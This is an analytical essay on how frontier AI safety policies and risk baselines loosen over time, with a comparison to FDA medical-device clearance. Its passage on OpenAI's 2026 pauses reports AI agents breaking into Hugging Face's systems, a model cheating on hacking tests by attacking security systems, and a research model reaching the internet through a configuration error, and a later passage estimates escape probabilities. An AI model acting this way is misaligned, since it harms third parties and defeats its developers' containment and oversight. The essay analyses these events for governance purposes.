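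Much of their approval rested on the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significant risks beyond those of the public ones. It assesses both overall and marginal risk and explains why the company decided to go ahead. This is closer to an aggregate view than testing one model at a time, but it leaves out other companies' models. The reports also set no limit on risk, so Anthropic could conclude that the risk from the whole industry was unacceptably high and still release its next model.

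Anthropic writes the reports, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. If a decision to go ahead depends partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, must approve the report. Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a model was extremely capable and the report was heavily redacted. Two months later, Version 3.2 partly addressed criticism of this arrangement by letting the trustees request an outside review and approve the reviewer.

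### How two AI research thresholds became one

From March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for models that do AI research. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

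On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised for models of that ability.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single one, which a model meets if it can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic had already used that measure for the higher threshold, so the change in effect removed the lower one and the duty to write an affirmative case. A model that could replace entry-level researchers without doubling the pace of progress would no longer trigger any requirement in this category, though a Risk Report might include some of what the affirmative case would have covered.

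Anthropic revised the limit when it removed this test. The timing suggests that the company was about to reach the limit, but the public record is equally consistent with it no longer being able to apply the test reliably.

In version 3.1 of its safety policy, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is probably easier, because researchers who get twice as much done may still be limited by the number of chips they have. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

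A company can meet a threshold for the pace of research before any of its products does, because its researchers can use models that customers can't. Anthropic's policy covers internal models too, so in November 2026 the company could say that it had met its AI research threshold even though its newest released model had not. Meeting the threshold has modest consequences. Version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company says are not hard commitments.

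### Do developers' policies weaken over time?

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' safety policies. Seven of the developers had revised their policies, which gave Zhu twelve pairs of successive versions to compare. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Zhu counted only material changes, such as changes to a commitment's scope, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company.

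Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Results varied a good deal among the four developers discussed here.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
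| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The 75% excludes new commitments, of which Zhu found 173 across all the developers. With those included, about 48% of the changes were weakenings. A company that replaced ten promises with ten different but equally strong ones would add ten removals and ten additions to the count, so whether a policy became weaker overall depends on how strong the new commitments are. The count also gives trivial and important changes equal weight.

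Some thresholds no longer include the numbers that gave them a fixed meaning. Google DeepMind used to define one of its AI research thresholds as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later text says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Without the dates, the baseline can move. If the pace of AI progress has already doubled since 2020–2024, it meets the example in the old wording. But if the company takes the last two years as the historical rate, the pace would have to double again, to four times that of 2020–2024. Anthropic's threshold still specifies its baseline years.

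Zhu found that for 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings, someone who read only the developer's own changelog or announcement would not learn which commitment had changed and in what direction. xAI published no account of its changes, so Zhu left it out of this comparison.

The study has important weaknesses. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding and did most of the checks. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models put the share of weakenings at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. Zhu also counted changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment as weakenings. Without those mixed cases, the overall share is 70%. The finding that most changes were weakenings therefore looks more reliable than the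 exact percentage. Nobody has done the same count for other industries, so it is unclear whether 75% is unusual.

None of this shows that gains in capability caused the weakening. Zhu compared texts and did not measure how capable each company's models were when it revised its policy. Competition, the cost of safeguards, new laws or a sensible decision to drop a badly drafted rule could each produce the same numbers. A better test would separate the commitments that a new model was about to trigger from those that no model was near. If companies mostly weakened the first group, there would be a much stronger case that capability gains weaken the limits. Anthropic's lower research threshold would fall in the first group, but it is only one example.

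### Failure rates and growing use

A limit can also allow more harm without any change to its wording. In August 2025, xAI set one of its limits as a rate, so that it could deploy a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in its tests. Restricted queries are requests for dangerous help, such as help with a biological weapon.

If users make 10,000 such requests a month and the model performs as it did in testing, a failure rate just under 1 in 20 means almost 500 dangerous answers. At a million requests, it means almost 50,000. To keep the number at 500, the company would have to cut the failure rate to 1 in 2,000, which a fixed limit doesn't require. If the newer model also gives more useful answers, each failure does more harm.

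A rate per query also understates a persistent person's chance of getting an answer. Someone who tries 20 different wordings, each with an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, has about a 64% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent. A company may ban the account after a few tries, but a wording that works once may work every time.

A rate is useful because a company can measure it before release, when nobody knows how many people will use the model. Dangerous requests may also grow more slowly than total use if most new users are ordinary customers. A company could keep the rate as a release test and also limit the number of dangerous answers per month, estimating that number from samples of real conversations.

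The 1 in 20 figure comes from the August 2025 version of xAI's framework and may no longer be the company's limit, because xAI revised the framework in December 2025 and again in June 2026. Zhu found 44 material changes in the June revision, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a capability threshold can still restrain a company as its models improve, though the threshold was not the only cause of that restraint. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical. The High tier requires safeguards before release, but the break-in happened during testing.

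The other model had never been released, and OpenAI was not monitoring it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist said they had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that depend on a model's tier are of little use if the company misjudges the model's abilities.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical level. The company slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

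According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also began to monitor far more of its internal work, and the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the break-in, so the Critical threshold explains the slower work on Astra better than it explains the pause.

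By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra, calling it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The threshold had delayed the release and led OpenAI to add safeguards, as a tiered policy should, but it had not kept a Critical model off the market.

Some of the new safeguards seem to have made the model itself less dangerous. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards switched off, Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. That doesn't show how often Astra would cheat in other settings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI again paused the training and evaluation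 of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI also held back several models that year, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, a change Constantin described as a rewrite. It does not seem to have published a replacement by mid-November. EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI had rated its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, so the old tiers were still in use.

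OpenAI had instead added requirements around those tiers. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework to put this into rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release. Models must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, EconoTimes reported. These requirements became stricter as the models improved, whereas a fixed limit restrains less. OpenAI introduced them after two containment failures and remains free to change them.

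### Why fixed compute triggers miss more over time

Some laws use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a rough substitute for testing what the model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet such laws, and that framework uses legal compute thresholds. The company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them, and OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the legal framework in May 2026.

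A compute trigger is easy to check, and it works well while ability depends mainly on the amount of training. But models can also gain ability from better training methods, better data, access to tools or more time to reason before answering. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. If a model initially took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, enough to trigger the EU's presumption, a new model with the same ability would take only 10²⁴ four years later, well below the threshold. The trigger may still cover more models each year, because companies are also training larger ones, but it excludes a growing number whose abilities would once have required enough compute to cross the threshold.

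Anthropic's first policy required a "6x scaling buffer", a margin to keep a model from crossing a capability threshold unnoticed as training compute grew by up to six times. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because it could not confidently predict with its techniques what a model would be able to do with that much more compute. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

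## Measuring an AI model's risk against models already released

A company can also bring a model within its risk limit by choosing what to compare it with. Many developers' safety policies consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline. If the baseline includes models already on the market, it rises with every more dangerous release, so the same limit allows more total risk. A baseline that assumes a world without modern AI stays roughly constant.

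### A baseline before AI or after it

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call these choices "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming people have only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that do the most to enable harm.

Suppose a group of novices has a 2% chance of making a chemical weapon with books and a search engine, a 10% chance with the best model on the market and an 11% chance with a new one. The new model adds nine percentage points of risk over the pre-AI baseline but one point over the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but a company that limits added risk to five points could release the model only if it used the post-AI baseline.

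*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts can estimate a pre-AI baseline. They estimate each step of a specific scenario, such as a cyberattack, as if nobody had a language model, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They then repeat the estimate with a model included. The method is hard to apply to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no earlier rate of such events to use as a baseline.

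Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. A statement that a model adds little risk could therefore mean either that AI has barely changed the danger or that an earlier model had already changed it a great deal.

### Eight releases that each add 20%

Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 20% riskier than the riskiest one already available. The table sets the starting risk at 1 and compares this rule with two that use a fixed baseline.

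| Releases | Each may add 20% to the latest level | Each may add 20% of the starting level | All together may add 20% of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 2.60 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 8.92 | 3.40 | 1.20 |

After eight releases, the risk is 1.2⁸, or 4.3 times the starting level, and every model has passed. The eighth release alone adds 0.72 times the starting level, more than three times as much as the first, because each 20% increase applies to a higher level of risk. If a company had gone straight from the starting level to the eighth model, it would have added 330% and failed.

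The rule also becomes looser as releases become more frequent. Eight releases take four years if one company releases two models a year, but only one year if four companies each do. A company whose new model is 44% riskier than the last can also release an intermediate version first, so that both pass.

Real risk may grow more slowly than in this example, which assumes that every release uses its whole allowance and that nothing reduces the danger between releases. If each model adds 10%, the total after eight models is only 2.1 times the starting level, and better defences could lower it further. But risk would still grow, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in risk.

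That paper warns especially about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can withdraw a closed model, which lowers the baseline again, but nobody can recall published weights, so an open release raises the baseline permanently. The paper recommends that developers never justify an open release by comparing it with their own previous open release.

A moving baseline can loosen oversight as well as the risk limit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This directs effort to the releases that make the most difference. But as the best closed models improve, an open model of a given ability goes from needing the most intensive testing to needing only the lighter measures, though it is just as dangerous.

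### What six companies' policies allow

Thirteen organisations had published AI safety frameworks by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), found that at least six of them considered risk relative to competitors' models, though some did so only implicitly.

| Company | What it compares its model with | Date of this wording |
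|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A competitor's High or Critical model that lacks comparable safeguards | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | The risks that other developers' AI systems pose anyway | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | September 2025 |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
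| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools | February 2025 |

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit, and the framework containing it was still in use in late 2026. The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to prove that they are stronger. Despite these conditions, the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

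Anthropic justified the similar exception in its old policy by arguing that it would add little to the risk itself. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has no required safeguards of that kind to lower. Under this version, the company may instead argue that its models add little to a risk that is already high across the industry. If it does, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to press for regulation. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

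Comparison with competitors can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. If the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay the model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards or wait. The policy requires less evidence for going ahead: Anthropic has to report only what it knows about its competitors, which may be little because the industry is secretive.

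Parts of the policy keep a baseline from before advanced AI. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do using the best models of 2023. The AI research threshold mentioned the years 2018–2024 in February 2026. It no longer does, but it still refers to the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It kept a provision for lowering security on a model no more capable than others already available. The earlier text, as quoted in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), required that those other models not have "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September text required only that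 they have weaker security, which is easier to satisfy. Google DeepMind has since issued version 3.1.

Meta builds the comparison into its threshold. It asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and counts the risk as critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release models that could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, and the attack needs at least one of them. Neither model is critical by this test, because the terrorist could use the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

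Courts have faced this problem. In an example from the same brief, a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gave an extreme example with invented numbers. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever system comes first has a 90% chance of doing so. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so each of the three can say that its participation adds less than three percentage points. Those three contributions total less than nine points, and no developer's figure includes the remaining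 80 or so.

### Why compare with other models at all

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their overall probability. A company can much more easily give a task to two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and compare the results. But this is a reason to use a pre-AI baseline rather than a competitor's model, which the company may know very little about.

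The better argument for comparing a model with its competitors is that safeguards on one model may achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them. If one chatbot refuses to help a terrorist, he can go to another. The company that refused has spent money and annoyed some legitimate users without making anybody safer. It may also lose customers to the less careful company, though Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

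Fixed baselines also have problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, argues that a standard frozen in 2023, for example, could hold back a developer whose competitors ignore it. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, an analyst who compares today's risk with 2023's may attribute to a model an increase that would have happened without it. The analyst can correct for this by asking what the risk would be today if modern AI didn't exist, but it becomes harder every year to imagine the world without it.

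### Three judgements before lowering a safeguard

To use a clause like OpenAI's, a company must judge how capable the competitor's model is, how good the competitor's safeguards are, and whether lowering its own safeguards would raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how to make these judgments.

Companies find it difficult to judge the capabilities of even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published scores, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. If it overestimates that model, it will lower its own safeguards in the mistaken belief that the danger already exists. Testing each other's models, as companies have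 sometimes done, would help.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons. Others, such as measures taken before release, may not be apparent to someone using the competitor's model. Different techniques may also work equally well, so the lack of a familiar one is weak evidence that a model is poorly protected. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.

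Even if the company knew everything about the competitor's model, it would have to decide how much extra risk counts as "meaningful" and which safeguards it could weaken without exceeding that amount. For deliberate misuse, weakening safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only if malicious users know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. None of these conditions is certain. Many people use the best-known model, which may not be the least protected one, and running an open model takes some skill and computing power. Combining models is a particular concern because one may be good at a step that another does badly.

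If a company got each of the three judgements right nine times in ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only 73% of the time. Its mistakes probably aren't independent, since a company under commercial pressure has the same reason to overrate a competitor's model and underrate the competitor's safeguards.

### Risks that grow with the number of users

The argument from competitors' models works best when one available model is enough to make the harm possible. If a small group wants to build a weapon and already has a model that will help, another such model may add very little risk. To a first approximation, the risk depends on the most dangerous model the group can get.

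Accidents are different because their number grows with the number of users. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice, help with suicide and damage to users' mental health. Suppose company A has 10 million users and its chatbot seriously harms one in a million each month, while company B has 100 million users and harms one in 10 million. Each harms 10 people a month. A's chatbot already poses the higher risk, but only to A's users. If B lowers its safeguards to A's level, B will harm 100 people a month, and the total will rise from 20 to 110.

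B might reply that its strict chatbot will drive users to A. If half of them leave, A will harm 60 people a month and B will harm 5. The total of 65 is much worse than 20 but much better than 110. B's safeguards would be useless only if nearly everyone left.

The argument is even weaker for loss of control. If each poorly controlled model independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2% with two models and nearly 10% with ten. Several escaped models could also make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

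### Slow erosion, and whether anyone has used the clauses

Safety standards could fall quickly or slowly under these clauses. In a race to the bottom, one reckless developer releases a poorly protected model and the others cut their safeguards to keep up. Critics also describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company makes a small change that looks reasonable on its own and nobody notices the combined effect. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", so the developers' own industry body accepts that it could happen.

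OpenAI's conditions offer more protection against the race than against the creep. OpenAI must remain more protective than its competitor, so it can't undercut the worst company. But if the competitor's safeguards stop half of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. The requirement not to meaningfully raise overall risk would have to prevent that drop. If OpenAI compared each adjustment with the risk level at the time, several small adjustments could each pass and then compound, as in the eight-release example. Comparing them all with the risk level on one fixed date would prevent this, but the clause doesn't require it.

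No developer appears to have publicly invoked such a clause. OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, and there is no sign that it has. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". The boiling-frog argument is therefore a so far untested prediction about how companies will behave. Some comparisons with existing models may also leave no public evidence. When Meta, Microsoft or Amazon compares a model with existing tools to decide whether it crosses a threshold at all, the comparison could affect any release without the company lowering a safeguard or announcing anything.

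Reporting absolute risk makes a slow rise easier to see. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A comparison with competitors might have shown no change, since their models could have become riskier too. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approved of Anthropic's reporting of both absolute and marginal risk, but doubted that companies would honour a threshold when a model crossed it in a way they considered harmless.

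Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. One company can do the first two alone. The third is harder because, as the Oxford AI governance group AIGI (2025) points out, society accepts the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion covers one company's procedures at a time.

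### The European code and the rail rule

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly permits comparison with other models. Williams and colleagues read its Commitment 6, on security, as allowing a developer to take openly available models into account. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the code allows this for safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous answers. A model safety framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the code has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models" under risk assessment, which suggests that comparison has some role in assessing risk too.

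Other industries use marginal risk more strictly. American regulators clear many medical devices by comparing them with older ones. Under a European transport principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new rail system, for example, must not be more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

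GAMAB also uses a moving baseline, but it allows no increase in risk. In the eight-release example, risk would stay at 1, and any system that improved on the state of the art would raise the standard for the next. If a developer instead compares its model with the least protected one on the market, the worst company sets the standard.

The rail rule would still not limit the total harm from AI, because new trains often replace old ones, whereas a new AI model may be used alongside existing models.

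## Risk classes and approval tests for medical AI

Makers bring most AI medical devices to market in the United States by showing that the device is equivalent to one already on sale. How much evidence they need depends first on the device's risk class. Neither the class nor the comparison depends on how many patients doctors will use the device on.

### How a device gets its class

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers simple devices such as tongue depressors, whose makers mostly have to follow general rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing. Class II devices must also meet special controls, such as performance tests. Class III covers devices that sustain life, such as pacemakers, and others whose failure could do serious harm. These generally need premarket approval, which requires their makers to show that they are safe and effective, usually with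 clinical trials.

A device's class depends on what its maker intends it to do and how badly a failure could hurt a patient. Two programs that look for the same fractures in X-rays are in the same class even if one reads 1,000 images a year and the other 10 million. The number of patients matters in only one part of American device law. The maker of a device for a condition that affects no more than 8,000 people a year can apply for an exemption from proving that the device works. This exemption exists because rare conditions are hard to study, and is unrelated to total harm.

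In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a matrix that categorizes software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the importance of the software's output to the doctor's decision. Category IV is the riskiest. The table also gives the class that EU guidance assigns under the current European rules, whose classes run from I through IIa and IIb to III.

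| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output guides the next step in care | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Not serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

The European classes come from Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if the decision could lead to a serious deterioration in health or an operation, and to III if the decision could lead to death or irreversible harm. A similar category covers software that monitors the body, and all other software is in class I. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, this leaves virtually no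 medical software in class I. Makers of software in class IIa or above must have it assessed by a "notified body", a private organisation that European governments authorise to check devices before sale.

### Matching a device already on sale

Most class II devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The maker chooses a device that is already legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A maker with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses a low- or moderate-risk device without comparing it to a predicate. Once authorised, that device can be a predicate for others.

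A predicate doesn't have to be the best device on the market. Imagine a program, cleared ten years ago, that finds 80% of the nodules in lung scans. Most developers could reach only 75% at the time, so the comparison kept most of them out. Good programs now find 95%, but a developer whose program finds 82% can still choose the old program as the predicate. The new program misses 18 nodules in 100, while a good one misses 5. The standard hasn't changed, but it has become easy to meet. Because newer diagnostic programs tend to be better, an old baseline is more lenient for them than a recent one, whereas for general AI models an old baseline is usually stricter.

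Choosing the newest predicate each time can also let performance decline gradually. Studies have a limited number of patients, so a reviewer can't insist that a new device perform exactly as well as its predicate. If the reviewer accepts a loss of two percentage points each time, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% in five steps, doubling the number of missed cases. The 510(k) test doesn't require anyone to compare the fifth new device with the original predicate. That decline is the worst case, and makers who want customers have good reason to improve on their predicates.

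The intended use can drift in the same way. The first program might read scans of adults from one type of scanner, for specialist radiologists. The second adds another type of scanner, the third adds emergency patients, and the fourth is for general hospital doctors. The FDA can treat a modest change like these as the same intended use if it raises no new safety questions. But by the fourth program, the patients, machines and users may all differ from those in the original study.

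### What AI clearances are based on

In 2024 the FDA cleared 155 AI devices through the 510(k) route, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Their makers compared them with 141 different main predicates, of which 137 (97%) had themselves gone through 510(k), so nearly all of these comparisons rested on an earlier one. The study identified 91 of the predicates as AI devices. The other 50, about a third, were conventional technology, so in those cases makers compared an AI device with a non-AI one.

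There is less evidence that AI companies rely on very old predicates. For the 14 predicates that more than one of the 2024 devices used, the median time from clearance to reuse was 1.4 years. Those 14 may not be typical. If they are, makers mostly avoid weak, old comparators, but the chains of predicates grow quickly, by about seven links in ten years.

None of this shows that performance falls along the chain. Researchers would have to run successive devices on the same scans to find out, because makers publish too little to work it out from documents. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. The FDA listed all of them as class II, and 668 had gone through 510(k). Public summaries gave details of a study for 368 devices, only six of which had a randomised trial. Summaries for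 fewer than half of the 691 gave the number of patients or images tested, and the median was 300.

A study that small can easily miss a gradual decline. If 60 of 300 patients have the disease and the software finds 52 of them, its measured sensitivity is 87%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 76% to 93%. That range is too wide to reveal a loss of two percentage points per device.

Two devices that are each equivalent to a predicate may still give different measurements. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, concludes that clearance establishes neither that current devices give comparable measurements nor that patients benefit from them.

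*Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* looked at 69 AI devices for detection, diagnosis and triage, and found eight products whose makers had returned to the FDA with improved versions.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, had no predicate. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018, making it the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It also faced something close to a fixed limit on errors, because the company had discussed numerical targets with the FDA and agreed to them before the trial.

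Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Doctors can treat it best when they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as they should. IDx-DR is an autonomous AI system meant to diagnose the disease in primary care clinics. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it at ten such clinics on 900 people who had diabetes but no known eye disease.

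The clinics' own staff, who had never photographed eyes before, took two pictures of each eye after four hours of training. One part of the software checked the quality of the pictures and prompted them to retake poor ones. Another part looked for signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and combined them to report whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, which three expert readers graded without seeing the software's result. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

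Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears.

| | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target | Result, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

Both results beat the targets, but the evidence is stronger for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity begins at 81.8%, so the trial is strong evidence that the software finds more than 75% of cases, but not that it finds more than 85%. A further 40 people had no usable expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is above the 75% that the trial had to rule out.

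The software found 173 of the 198 people with the disease, and the 25 it missed mostly had less advanced damage. It found 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed that their sight was in danger, including all 16 with the most advanced form. In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists examining patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

Measured performance also depends heavily on where the maker tests the software. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. In the clinics, the software missed about four times as many cases, partly because newly trained staff took the pictures and partly because the experts graded better images than the software had. A sensitivity target of 85% would be much easier to meet in the laboratory.

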